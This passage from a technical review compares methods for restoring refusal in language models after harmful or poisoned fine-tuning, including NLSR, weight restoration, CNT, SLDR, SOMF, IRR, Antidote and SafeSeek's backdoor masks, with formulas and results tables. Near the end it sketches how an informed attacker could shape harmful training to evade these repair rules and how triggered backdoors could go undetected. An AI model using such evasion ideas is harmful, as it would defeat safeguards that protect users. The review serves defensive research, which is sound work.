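The formula that Yi and colleagues print for step 5 doesn't quite describe a transplant. Call the marked part of each matrix B₁ and A₁, and the unmarked part B₂ and A₂. Multiplying out the adapter's update gives four terms:

BA = B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂

The printed correction adds B₁A₁ from the donor to B₂A₂ from the fine-tuned model, but omits the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁. As a result, it can change the update even when the two models are identical, in which case a transplant should change nothing. Suppose one entry of the update is 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11, where 1 and 2 come from B and 3 and 4 come from A, and the mask marks every number except the 2. The printed formula keeps 1 × 3 but drops 2 × 4, which is a cross term, so the entry falls from 11 to 3.

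If the masks mark 20% of each matrix and the marks are independent, the formula drops 32% of all such products. The line for skipped layers has a similar fault. Read literally, it keeps only the marked part of those layers, but according to the accompanying text, the transplant applies only to the other layers. Yi and colleagues print the same formula in the 2025 conference version.

This may well be an error in the notation rather than in the experiments. A reimplementation should overwrite the marked numbers in B and A before multiplying the matrices, because that order keeps all four kinds of term.

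### How much harm NLSR removed

Each fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples. Between 1% and 30% of them were harmful, and the rest came from SST-2, a task of labelling film reviews as positive or negative. The main comparison was with Safe LoRA, a 2024 method by Hsu and colleagues that works on whole layers. If a layer's update departs far from a subspace associated with safety training, Safe LoRA projects the update back onto that subspace. The table gives the harmfulness scores, in per cent.

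| Harmful share of the data | No repair | Safe LoRA | NLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34.2 | 37.5 | 8.1 |
| 5% | 56.6 | 52.1 | 20.4 |
| 10% | 67.9 | 57.4 | 27.6 |
| 20% | 72.9 | 59.0 | 30.5 |
| 30% | 73.8 | 59.3 | 27.3 |
| Mean | 61.1 | 53.1 | 22.8 |

Mean accuracy on the film reviews was 94.8% without repair, 94.0% with Safe LoRA and 95.1% with NLSR. NLSR removed well over half of the harm without lowering this accuracy. But when 5% or more of the training data was harmful, the repaired model still gave unsafe answers to between a fifth and a third of harmful requests.

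Safe LoRA barely improved safety here, perhaps partly because the set-up used a single threshold throughout. According to Li and colleagues' survey, it keeps safety close to that of the original model. The comparison on other tasks is more informative. On school mathematics, Safe LoRA reduced accuracy from 51.0% to 27.2%, while the model repaired with NLSR scored 55.6%. On sorting news stories by topic, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 75.7% with Safe LoRA and to 87.8% with NLSR. This is good evidence that choosing positions within a layer can preserve skills that a whole-layer correction damages.

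NLSR worked much less well on some models than on others. With 5% harmful data, it reduced the harmfulness score from 53.1% to 18.4% in Mistral-7B but only from 56.3% to 36.4% in Qwen2-7B. The kind of safety training mattered even more. Across four kinds of preference training, scores after repair ranged from 17.0% to 31.9%. When safety training consisted of supervised fine-tuning alone, the score fell only from 53.3% to 46.6%. Yi and colleagues attribute this to weaker safety in the neurons. It may also be because step 1 extends the difference that preference training makes, and a model without preference training has no such difference.

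### What the amplified donor contributes

Yi and colleagues also ran the transplant without amplification, which amounts to copying from the ordinary safety-trained model. The harmfulness scores show how much the donor matters:

| Task in the fine-tuning data | No repair | Ordinary donor | Amplified donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 55.7 | 44.4 | 29.9 |
| School mathematics | 53.2 | 41.5 | 25.1 |

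The ordinary donor removed 11 or 12 points and the amplified one 26 to 28. More than half of NLSR's effect thus came from installing stronger safety training than the model had before the attack, and less than half from restoring what it had lost. (The paper's main results for these two tasks are about 10 points better still, at 19.7% and 15.4%, under what look like the same settings. The random choice of layers may account for some of the gap.)

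The choice of positions also mattered. Transplanting random positions lowered the film-review model's score from 56.6% to 46.1%. Choosing positions with any of three established scoring methods lowered it to between 30.1% and 31.4%, and NLSR's own scoring lowered it to 20.4%. Yi and colleagues attribute the drop from random transplants to safety neurons that were included by chance.

Yi and colleagues also found that their scoring and two of the established methods agreed on more than 60% of the neurons in a layer. Eswar and colleagues' two best attribution methods shared only 3% to 6% of their top rows. These results don't necessarily conflict, because long lists can agree fairly well even if the methods disagree about what belongs at the top. Yi and colleagues' lists covered 30% of the neurons, so random lists would already agree on about 30%, whereas Eswar and colleagues compared the top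 1%.

### Restoring weights until the harmful direction matches

NLSR uses the donor to choose positions and the damaged model only to choose layers. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the damage to guide the choice of every weight. Their donor is the original model.

The method depends on what the researchers call the harmful direction. To compute it, they give the model 256 harmful prompts and average its hidden states at the last token of each, two thirds of the way up the layers. It is a single average, whereas Siu and colleagues' refusal direction was the difference between two. The researchers first tested whether such averages affect behaviour by pushing the hidden states of five undamaged chat models away from the harmful average and towards the average for harmless prompts. The share of harmful questions that the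 models answered harmfully rose from at most 12% to between 45% and 82%.

Fine-tuning moves the harmful direction, and the repair moves it back. In each round, the algorithm does the following:

1. It measures the cosine similarity between the harmful direction of the fine-tuned model and that of the original.
2. It computes, for every weight up to the chosen layer, whether a small increase or a small decrease would bring the two directions closer together.
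3. It makes a weight a candidate only if the helpful change leads towards the original value. Suppose a weight was 0.3 in the original and is 0.5 now. If lowering it helps, it becomes a candidate. If raising it helps, it stays at 0.5.
4. It takes the candidates with the largest gradients, up to 0.2%, and sets them to their original values.

Twenty rounds can therefore restore at most about 4% of the weights. Every weight's value comes from one of the two models, so this is a transplant even though the algorithm uses gradients, as training does.

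To protect the new skill, the algorithm also checks performance on the customer's task after five trial rounds. If performance has dropped by more than 5%, the algorithm starts again, this time undoing a fifth of the restored weights after every round. It picks the weights to undo by the same method in reverse, using harmless prompts from the customer's data and the fine-tuned model as the target. After the trial phase, the algorithm also stops if task performance drops by more than 5%.

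### Results and costs of the restoration

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned five chat models of 2 to 13 billion parameters on five tasks, each with five levels of contamination, from no harmful examples to 1,500. Across these 125 models, repair lowered the average harmfulness score from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced task performance by 2.93%. The starting average is low because fine-tuning barely affected some models' safety. With 1,500 harmful examples, almost every model scored above 50% before repair, and repair brought most of them close to or below their scores from before fine-tuning.

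Repair reduces task performance only slightly, partly because the stopping rule favours task performance over safety when the two conflict. Yang and colleagues attribute the weaker results on classification tasks to this rule. The clearest case is Mistral-7B, fine-tuned to detect toxic prompts on data that included 1,500 harmful examples. On HEx-PHI, a standard set of harmful requests where lower scores are safer, repair reduced its score from 96.1% to 47.3%, still above the original model's 35.5%. Repair also left Qwen2.5-32B, the largest model in the study, slightly less safe than it was originally. It scored 2.4% before fine-tuning, 51% to 55% afterwards and 4% to 5% after repair.

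In a separate trial, the researchers fine-tuned the five chat models on 100 harmful examples and nothing else. These are the harmfulness scores on HEx-PHI:

| Model | Original | After the attack | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 2.7 | 64.2 | 0.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 63.6 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.0 | 60.3 | 0.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.5 | 87.3 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 11.5 | 71.5 | 1.8 |

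The repair had no new skill to preserve in this trial. Mistral gave harmful answers to more than a third of these requests before the attack but, oddly, to almost none after the repair, even though the repair only copies weights from the pre-attack model. The repaired model mixes weights from the attacked and original models, and it can refuse more requests than either of them.

Yang and colleagues trace this overshoot to the internal states that harmless prompts produce. In all five repaired models, these states lay closer to the original model's harmful direction than they had in the original model. That explains the extra refusals of harmful requests, but it could equally cause refusals of harmless ones. Yang and colleagues didn't count those, though they did measure performance on the five tasks and on general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming.

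The restoration changed no layers above two thirds of the model's depth, and raising the cut-off helped little. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that the upper layers of a poisoned model still produce refusals when they receive a clean state from the layers below. It fits less well with the work of Guo and colleagues, who studied fine-tuning on harmless data and located the decisive change near the last layer.

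The method requires little besides computing time. On one A100 graphics processor, an optimised version took 10 minutes for a 2-billion-parameter model, 47 minutes for 7 billion and 230 minutes for 32 billion. Using 16 harmful prompts worked nearly as well as using 256.

Yang and colleagues also compared restoration with retraining on a task of detecting AI-written text. For retraining, they added as many refusals to the training data as there were harmful examples. Across ten comparisons, harmfulness scores ranged from 0.1% to 35.6% after retraining and from 0.0% to 6.7% after restoration, but the retrained models performed better on the task in all ten, by up to 6 points. In one model, they also tried adding the missing part of the harmful direction to the activations at run time, without changing the weights. The harmfulness score fell from 56.4% to 20.1%, but task performance dropped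 from 94.3 to 86.6. Knowing the direction is evidently not enough to repair the model well, and changing a few selected weights did less damage to the task than shifting the whole activation state.

### Borrowing refusal from a related model

NLSR and the restoration method use an earlier version of the recipient model as the donor. Cross-Model Neuron Transfer (CNT) takes weights from a different published model with the same architecture. It has three components that the other methods lack.

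Zhao and colleagues test whether two models are compatible using a measure they call the rejection rate. They copy a random 10% of the donor's weights into the recipient, measure how far its next-word probabilities shift, and average the results over several random selections. A low rate means that the copied weights change the recipient's predictions little. The average rate was 0.013 for Llama-3-8B paired with models derived from it, and 0.039 for Llama-3.1-8B paired with those same models. Matching dimensions are therefore not enough to ensure compatibility, and a shared history helps.

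Another is a set of paired probe requests. For each harmful request, a commercial chatbot writes a harmless version with the same topic and grammar. For example, "How to perform a phishing attack?" becomes "How to protect against phishing attacks?" Because the two requests differ in little besides the harm, a difference in how the model processes them is more likely to relate to refusal than to topic or phrasing.

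The third component, path-wise attribution, scores each weight by what it would contribute to the change from recipient to donor. A gradient measured in the recipient predicts only the effect of a tiny change, and a transplant is a large jump. Zhao and colleagues therefore move all the weights from recipient to donor in small equal steps and measure the gradient at every step. The quantity they track is a loss with two parts. It falls as the model's answers to harmful requests approach the donor's, and it rises if answers to the harmless twins drift away from the recipient's. A weight's score is

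score = −(donor value − recipient value) × average gradient along the path

Suppose a weight is 0.4 higher in the donor, and the gradients along the path are −0.5, −0.3, −0.1 and +0.1. Their average is −0.2, so the score is 0.08, which means copying the weight should help. Using only the first gradient would give a score of 0.2. The scores are still approximate, because the path changes every weight at once, while the transplant changes only a tiny fraction of them.

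Zhao and colleagues choose how many of the top-scoring weights to copy by starting with a large share and repeatedly halving it, checking both refusal and general ability each time. When a share no longer meets their criteria, they stop and use the previous one.

Two trials used CNT to strengthen refusal in Hermes-2-Pro-Llama-3-8B, a popular community model, and a Salesforce model tuned from Llama-3-8B. The donor was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's safety-trained version. The test used 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests. A response counted as correct if the model refused a harmful request or answered a harmless one, so a model that refused everything would score 50%.

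| | Hermes | Salesforce model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weights copied | 0.023% | 0.012% |
| Change in refusal accuracy, CNT | +44.7 points | +37.0 points |
| Change in refusal accuracy, LoRA training on 6,000 examples | +34.3 points | +33.5 points |
| Change in general knowledge score (MMLU), CNT | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |

In related tests, the repaired Hermes model scored about 95%, which implies that it started near 50%, the score of a model that answers everything. In a model of 8 billion weights, 0.023% is fewer than 2 million. The paper's wider range, up to 0.24%, includes trials with other aims. Zhao and colleagues also found that copying more weights stopped helping after a point and could reduce the benefit.

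Both recipient models lacked refusal behaviour because their developers had tuned them for other purposes. Neither had a backdoor or had undergone poisoned fine-tuning. The trials thus show that copying about a million well-chosen weights from a closely related model can supply refusal where it is missing. A poisoned model may be harder to repair, because its training rewarded harmful answers and the transplant would have to overcome that.

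*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) addresses the same question with much larger transplants. Its hybrids combine a base model with whole components of a safety-trained one, such as all the attention matrices, all the feed-forward matrices or a block of consecutive layers. The feed-forward hybrids did well enough that the study then divided the feed-forward weights into blocks of four layers. It concludes that these weights, especially in the middle of the network, encode refusal, which supports the usual focus on feed-forward neurons. But the recipient was again a base model without safety training, not a damaged model.

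### Training two layers instead of copying

A defender can also work on whole layers without a donor's weights. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *SLDR*, scale each layer's weights up and down by 10% or 20% and count how often the model refuses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. They select the layer that raises refusal most when scaled up and the layer that lowers it most, which are layers 13 and 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After the customer fine-tunes the model, they train a LoRA adapter on these two layers alone, using 100 harmful prompts and safe responses.

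On the film-review task, with up to 20% harmful data, SLDR cut the average harmfulness score from 11.54% to 0.08% and barely changed accuracy (92.32% against 92.39%). The problem was easier than NLSR's, which helps explain why these numbers look far better. With 10% harmful data, the unrepaired model scored 11.4% in the SLDR study and 67.9% in the NLSR study. SLDR started from a chat model with Meta's full safety training, while NLSR started from a base model with a few thousand safety examples. The two studies also used different classifiers to score harmfulness.

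SLDR's accuracy also depends on a switch that turns the adapter on only if a prompt looks harmful. Before the model answers, the system compares the model's internal state on the prompt with stored examples of harmful and harmless prompts. Accuracy on the news task was 84.3% with the switch and 72.7% with the adapter always on. But the attacked model still answers, without the adapter, every request that the switch classifies as harmless. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the responses were unsafe, only slightly fewer than the 66.8% without any defence.

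The careful choice of layers also explains little of the result. Training the adapter on all the other layers left a harmfulness score of 0.9% in Qwen2.5 and 0.2% in Mistral, compared with 0.2% and 0.1% for the selected pair. The case for careful selection is stronger in NLSR, where the gap between its own mask and a random one was much larger.

### With a trusted copy in hand

A company that holds the original model and the customer's data might prefer to filter the data and fine-tune again. Yang and colleagues tested five filters, and the best, GPT-4o, caught 1,108 of 1,500 harmful examples. The 392 it missed were enough to give three of the five models harmfulness scores between 26% and 51% on every task. Weight repair is therefore useful even to a defender who has the original model and could fine-tune it again.

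The better trials that copy from a trusted original reduce the harm from poisoned fine-tuning to a few per cent and keep nearly all of the new skill. But a clean copy doesn't guarantee this. Copying from an ordinary safety-trained donor reduced harm by only 11 or 12 points in NLSR's trials, whereas Yang and colleagues returned most of their models to the original level with the same kind of donor. They chose which weights to copy by measuring the damage and corrected their choice over many rounds, while NLSR made one pass and skipped about half the layers or more. Yang's models had also started with much more thorough safety training. Nobody has run the two methods on the same damaged model, so it is hard to say which of these differences matters most.

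All the attacks in these trials weakened refusal in general. None planted a trigger or came from an attacker who expected the repair. Yang and colleagues' method could easily miss a backdoor, because it looks for a shift in the model's response to harmful prompts. A backdoored model that still refuses those prompts when the trigger is absent may show hardly any shift, leaving the algorithm almost nothing to correct. A defender who knew the trigger could add it to the 256 prompts and make the shift visible.

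## Repair trials that mask out part of the fine-tuning update

A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer usually still has the original model, and it wants to keep what the model learned from fine-tuning. Masking methods therefore work on the update, which is the difference between the original and fine-tuned models, and undo only the changes that seem to have harmed safety. NLSR requires a donor model built with amplified safety training, but masking methods can use the original model instead.

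### Undoing part of an update

Suppose that fine-tuning changed four of five weights, and that a repairer blames the changes to weights 1 and 4 for the loss of safety:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.62 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| Update | +0.12 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.06 | +0.03 |
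| Mask | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Update after masking | 0 | 0 | −0.15 | 0 | +0.03 |
| Repaired | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Pruned instead | 0 | −0.20 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.33 |

Adding the masked update to the original weights returns weights 1 and 4 to 0.50 and 0.80, the same values that a transplant from the starting model would give them.

Pruning, shown in the last row, sets the marked weights themselves to zero, so weight 4 drops from 0.74 to 0, although fine-tuning had changed it by only 0.06.

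Two simple methods from 2024 serve as baselines. DARE, by Yu and colleagues, drops a random part of the update and scales up the rest, so if it drops half the changes, it doubles the others. Random dropping can't tell harmful changes from useful ones, and the rescaling keeps the update the same on average, so there is little reason to expect DARE to restore safety. RESTA, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, drops nothing. It adds a "safety vector" to all the weights:

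new w = w + (weight in a safe model − weight in an unsafe version of it)

Researchers typically create the unsafe version by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful answers. *TRACE* (2026) describes such parameter merging, including safety vectors and masks, as a dominant approach to repair after fine-tuning.

### SOMF: training the mask

The group behind NLSR had earlier tried to learn the mask by training. Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models*, call the method SOMF. It combines the safe starting model with the task update as follows:

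repaired model = safe model + λ × (mask × update)

Here a 1 in the mask keeps a change and a 0 drops it, which is the reverse of the table above. The parameter λ sets the overall strength of the update.

Training works by small adjustments, and a mask entry that can only be 0 or 1 doesn't allow any. SOMF therefore gives each change a trainable number *s* and computes a soft mask value from it:

m = sigmoid( (s + log(u / (1 − u))) / τ )

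The sigmoid function turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, *u* is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, and τ is a setting called the temperature. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a mask value of 0.88 and a draw of u = 0.2 gives 0.32. The higher *s* climbs, the more reliably the change survives. Each training step then has three parts:

1. Multiply the update by the current mask and add it to the safe model.
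2. Run the merged model on a prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer.
3. Adjust the *s* values by direct preference optimisation, so that the safe answer becomes more likely. The weights of both models stay fixed.

One variant, SOMF-c, uses the soft (continuous) values, and SOMF-b rounds them to a binary mask. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two.)

Yi and colleagues tested SOMF on WizardLM-7B-Uncensored, which they fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, and on TinyLlama-1.1B, in which they trained all the weights. They first gave both models safety training on 50,000 preference pairs, then fine-tuned them on ordinary data for Chinese, Hindi, English, code or mathematics. The damage to the models' safety behaviour was therefore a side effect of harmless training rather than the result of an attack.

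To measure safety, GPT-3.5 compared each answer to a harmful question with the base model's answer. The scores are evidently wins minus losses, since some are negative. The table shows averages over the five tasks, in per cent, and higher scores mean safer models.

| | WizardLM, CATQA | WizardLM, BeaverTails | TinyLlama, CATQA | TinyLlama, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting model | 76 | 53 | 34 | 47 |
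| After fine-tuning | 37 | 8 | 20 | 29 |
| DARE | 40 | 10 | 27 | 31 |
| RESTA | 52 | 9 | 39 | 46 |
| SOMF-c | 70 | 28 | 47 | 39 |
| SOMF-b | 77 | 34 | 44 | 44 |

SOMF was far ahead on WizardLM. On TinyLlama the result is mixed, and the paper makes SOMF look better than it was because it prints three of the BeaverTails averages in the wrong rows. Averaging the individual task scores, as in the table, puts RESTA slightly ahead of SOMF on BeaverTails. A gap of two points means little when the two test sets have only 110 and 140 questions.

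RESTA improved safety but cut TinyLlama's accuracy on school mathematics from 15.1% to 2.9%, while both versions of SOMF kept it above 15%. DARE mostly preserved task performance but did little to improve safety.

SOMF had an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained its mask on preference data they had not used in the original safety training, while the two baselines received no such training. Both SOMF variants made TinyLlama safer on CATQA than it had been before fine-tuning, so some of the gain may come from new safety training rather than from recovering the effects of the original.

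A single mask can also work for several fine-tuned models at once. Yi and colleagues averaged four of the WizardLM models into one, which scored 39 on CATQA. SOMF-b raised this score to 83, while mathematics accuracy fell from 11.3% to 8.2%.

### IRR: marking changes that oppose safety

*Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate), which replaces the trained mask with two measurements for each weight.

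The first measurement is a direction. Wu and colleagues fine-tune a copy of the original model on 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and subtract its weights from the original's. This gives a safety vector like RESTA's, which points from unsafe to safe. A change is suspect if it has the opposite sign:

change × safety vector ≤ 0

In the five-weight example, let the safety vector be −0.04, +0.02, −0.01, +0.05 and −0.02. Fine-tuning moved weights 1, 4 and 5 in the opposite direction to their entries in this vector. It moved weight 3 in the same direction as its entry, so weight 3 keeps its change, even though that change is the largest of the five.

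The second measurement is how much the weight matters for refusal. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability that the original model gives to its own refusals, a quantity known as the diagonal of the Fisher matrix:

importance of weight i = mean of (∂ log p(refusal) / ∂wᵢ)²

A high score means that a small change to the weight would noticeably change how likely the refusals are. The mask covers a chosen percentage of the suspect changes, starting with the most important weights. If weights 1 and 4 matter more than weight 5 and the mask covers two thirds of the suspect changes, it covers weights 1 and 4, as in the table. Removing the masked changes returns those weights to their original values.

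### Compensating for the removed changes

Some of the removed changes also helped with the task. The recalibration step adjusts the remaining weights to make up for them, using a formula from older work on shrinking neural networks:

adjustment = −(dᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ) × (column i of H⁻¹)

Here dᵢ is the change that weight i has lost. H is the Hessian, a matrix that in this method records how strongly the inputs to different weights vary together on examples of the task. Dividing by [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ, the entry for weight i, ensures that weight i loses exactly dᵢ. The other entries in column i of H⁻¹ determine how much each remaining weight moves.

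Take weights 1 and 5 alone, and suppose that each input has a mean square of 1 and that the mean of their product is 0.5. Then

H = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 1] and H⁻¹ = 1.33 × [1, −0.5; −0.5, 1]

When +0.12 is removed from weight 1, the adjustment adds 0.06 to weight 5, raising it from 0.33 to 0.39. This can make up for part of the lost effect because the two weights' inputs tend to be large together.

After this step the model is no longer a pure transplant, since weight 5 has a value that neither model had. The calculation uses only task data, so it doesn't check whether the adjustments bring back harmful behaviour. The adjustments matter less than the mask. When Wu and colleagues left out recalibration, the results got only slightly worse. When they picked the changes at random, or by importance without the sign test, the model lost much more task performance for the same gain in safety.

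### What IRR preserved

For the main trials, Wu and colleagues fully fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data for mathematics, code or Chinese. A separate model judged whether each answer was safe. The original chat model had answered nearly 100% of direct harmful requests and 83% of jailbreak prompts safely. The figures for the first two tasks are percentages:

| | Maths model: safe on direct requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Maths accuracy | Code model: safe on direct requests | Safe on jailbreaks | Code accuracy |
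|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80.1 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 70.0 | 27.4 | 19.0 |
| DARE | 80.2 | 34.5 | 43.0 | 70.2 | 28.4 | 18.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 99.9 | 82.9 | 22.6 | 99.9 | 79.4 | 11.9 |
| RESTA | 99.3 | 77.0 | 41.9 | 98.8 | 78.6 | 14.9 |
| IRR | 99.6 | 79.7 | 42.9 | 99.0 | 81.1 | 19.0 |

IRR brought safety almost back to the original level with no real loss of task performance. Its advantage over RESTA was smaller than its advantage over no repair. IRR and RESTA were about equally safe, and their accuracy differed by one point on mathematics and four points on code, or about seven of the code test's 164 problems. On Chinese, RESTA lost nearly four points of task performance and IRR lost none, but RESTA did better against jailbreaks (88.9% safe against 85.3%).

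IRR's masks covered 60% of the suspect changes for mathematics, 10% for code and 80% for Chinese, which offers little support for the idea that a handful of neurons accounts for the damage. This variation also makes it hard to choose an initial mask size for a new task, although IRR outperformed RESTA across a range of sizes. In a further trial on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a LoRA adapter, masks of 1% to 5% were enough to improve safety.

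In the one test with a poisoned dataset, Wu and colleagues mixed 1,000 harmful examples into the mathematics data. IRR again kept more task performance than RESTA as safety rose. They also added a version of IRR that keeps removing changes after all the suspect ones are gone, which suggests that the sign test alone may miss some of the damage from poisoning. The test favoured the defender, because the attack data and the safety vector data both came from the BeaverTails collection.

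### Antidote: deleting the weights themselves

Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, wanted a repair that would work whatever training settings the customer's fine-tuning had used. They wait until the fine-tuning is over and then prune the poisoned model directly, a step that doesn't use the starting model's weights. To choose what to delete, they run the poisoned model on 2,000 harmful prompts with harmful answers and score every weight:

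score = |weight| × size of its input

Antidote deletes the weights with the highest Wanda scores. A weight's Wanda score is its absolute value multiplied by the size of its input, so a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, and a weight of −0.9 with an input of size 1 scores 0.9. Engineers who compress models use the same score to choose weights to delete, but they delete the lowest-scoring ones.

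In the main trials, the researchers gave Llama-2-7B safety training on 5,000 examples, then fine-tuned it to label film reviews. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers to harmful requests and the accuracy in labelling reviews.

| Harmful share of the data | Unsafe, no repair | Unsafe, Antidote | Accuracy, no repair | Accuracy, Antidote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.3 | 52.9 | 95.9 | 93.6 |
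| 5% | 76.7 | 61.2 | 95.2 | 93.5 |
| 10% | 79.0 | 61.2 | 95.1 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 79.4 | 64.6 | 95.2 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 80.2 | 64.5 | 93.7 | 91.7 |

Antidote removed between 55% and 67% of the harm that poisoning added, but the repaired models still gave unsafe answers to more than 60% of the requests. Even without poisoning, the fine-tuned model answered half of them unsafely, and pruning that model didn't help. Accuracy on school mathematics fell from 21.9% to 16.1%.

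Pruning harder lowers both numbers. With a quarter of the weights gone, unsafe answers dropped to 57.0% and accuracy on the reviews to 80.1%. (The paper gives 20% as the default share, but its main results are identical to those of its 10% test.)

The repair was less sensitive to the learning rate, the size of each training step, than Lisa, a defence that acts during fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues raised the rate from 0.00001 to 0.001 on mathematics, unsafe answers stayed between 65% and 69% with Antidote but rose from 64% to 77% with Lisa.

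The deleted weights are probably not specifically harmful. Scoring weights on harmless instead of harmful data raised the average share of unsafe answers only from 67.4% to 68.5%. Deleting the largest weights without using any data gave 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when the score used 1,000 harmful examples. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmful data is necessary, but such small gaps fit better with pruning that mostly removes weights important for any text.

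*Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, describes adding purely random perturbations to a fine-tuned model as an "embarrassingly simple" remedy. If random noise can also reduce harmful behaviour, a drop after pruning is weak evidence that the pruned weights caused that behaviour.

### How the methods rank in later tests

Antidote's standing depends on what a repairer wants most. In the SLDR study, Zhang and colleagues poisoned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared several defences on the film-review task:

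| | Unsafe answers (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 11.5 | 92.4 |
| Antidote | 1.5 | 84.9 |
| Panacea | 5.2 | 89.3 |
| One-shot fine-tuning | 4.1 | 90.6 |
| SLDR | 0.1 | 92.3 |

Antidote removed most of the harm but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, and by 11.5 points on sorting news stories. Of the other defences in the study, only Lisa did worse on film-review accuracy. Antidote did better on Mistral-7B, where unsafe answers fell from 49.4% to 7.1% and accuracy fell by just over two points.

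The table's one-shot method comes from *Safety at One Shot*, which reports that brief training on a single safety example fully restores safety. Zhang and colleagues could not confirm this. On three further sets of harmful requests, the one-shot model gave unsafe answers more often than the unrepaired model (17.5% against 12.5% on HarmBench).

The best later evidence for RESTA's basic idea, adding a safety vector, comes from a software library that runs many repair methods under the same conditions. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmless data and averaged their refusal rates over seven sets of harmful requests. Adding the vector worked very well when the damage was mild. Llama-3.1-8B refused 77.5% of the requests after mathematics training and 96.7% after the repair, above the original model's 80.3%.

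The vector helped badly damaged models less. Training on code left Llama-3.2-3B with a refusal rate of only 13.6%, which the vector raised to 68.0%. A method that trains the model away from harmful answers raised it to 99.1%. The three best methods for patching weights after fine-tuning came within 0.3 percentage points of one another across eight pairs of model and task, so the choice among good patches may matter less than how badly the model was damaged.

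SOMF and IRR are harder to rank. Seth and colleagues include SOMF in their library, along with RESTA, NLSR and Antidote, but give no separate score for it, and IRR isn't on their list of representative methods. Wu and colleagues cite SOMF without testing it. When they retested the baselines, DARE failed again, but RESTA, which had barely helped WizardLM on BeaverTails, restored almost all the lost safety in Llama-2-7B-Chat, so rankings from a single starting model are not reliable.

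### Larger models, informed attackers and triggers

All the models in these repair trials had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Wu and colleagues estimate that IRR would take about 41 minutes on a model with 70 billion, but they measured only the running time at that size, not the safety of the result. The researchers also knew what had gone wrong in the models because they had caused the damage. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) criticises RESTA's published tests for using only models that its developers had fine-tuned, not third-party models with unknown training.

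An attacker who knows the scoring rule could probably exploit it. For a public model, the attacker could build an approximate safety vector from public data and penalise any change that opposes it during the harmful training. IRR's sign test would then keep much of the resulting update. Against Antidote, the attacker could try to spread the harmful behaviour over many weights that each score low. Coarser rules, such as removing an update's largest singular directions (the few patterns that account for most of the change), are open to the same kind of evasion.

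IRR and Antidote could also miss a backdoor, for the same reason that Yang and colleagues' restoration method might. IRR derives its safety vector from a model that has lost refusal on all inputs, and Antidote scores weights on harmful prompts without a trigger. SOMF's mask could in principle learn to drop the weight changes that create the backdoor, but only if its training prompts contained the trigger.

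## Cutting out a planted backdoor when the trigger is known

Two repair methods, SafeSeek and NEEDLE, compare how the model behaves with and without a known trigger. SafeSeek uses the comparison to choose which neurons to switch off. NEEDLE uses it to find a direction in the residual stream, then stops every neuron in the edited layers from writing along that direction.

Neither method needs a clean copy of the model, because both use the backdoored model's behaviour without the trigger as the target. After a perfect repair, the trigger would have no effect and the model's other behaviour would be unchanged.

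### One switch per neuron

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSeek*, attach a mask value to every neuron and train only these values, leaving the weights frozen. Their "neuron" is wider than a feed-forward unit and covers each output of any weight matrix in an attention or feed-forward block. The mask multiplies that output, so 1 leaves the neuron alone and 0 silences it. Each mask value comes from a trainable number *z*:

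m = sigmoid(z)

mask = 1 if m > 0.5, otherwise 0

Every *z* starts at 0.2, which gives m = 0.55, so all neurons start switched on. A neuron switches off when its *z* falls to zero or below.

A small change in *z*, say from 0.20 to 0.19, leaves the mask at 1 and the gradient at zero, a problem that SOMF avoided with soft mask values. SafeSeek keeps the hard mask and uses a straight-through gradient instead. When the model runs, each neuron is fully on or fully off. When the training algorithm computes its adjustments, it treats the hard mask as if it moved in step with the smooth value:

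∂mask / ∂m = 1

If turning a neuron down would reduce the training loss, its *z* drops a little at each step until the neuron switches off. Training keeps adjusting *z* after that, so the neuron can switch back on. The main benefit is that training uses the same all-or-nothing masks as the repaired model.

### A mask for the clean model and a mask for the backdoor

Yu and colleagues train two masks at the same time. One leaves a clean model, which is the repaired version. The other leaves a backdoor circuit, a small part of the network that should carry out the backdoor on its own. The training loss rewards four kinds of behaviour:

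- Under the clean mask, the model answers ordinary prompts as it did before.
- Under the clean mask, it answers triggered prompts as if the trigger were absent.
- Under the backdoor mask, it gives the attacker's response to triggered prompts.
- Under the backdoor mask, it does not give its normal answer to ordinary prompts.

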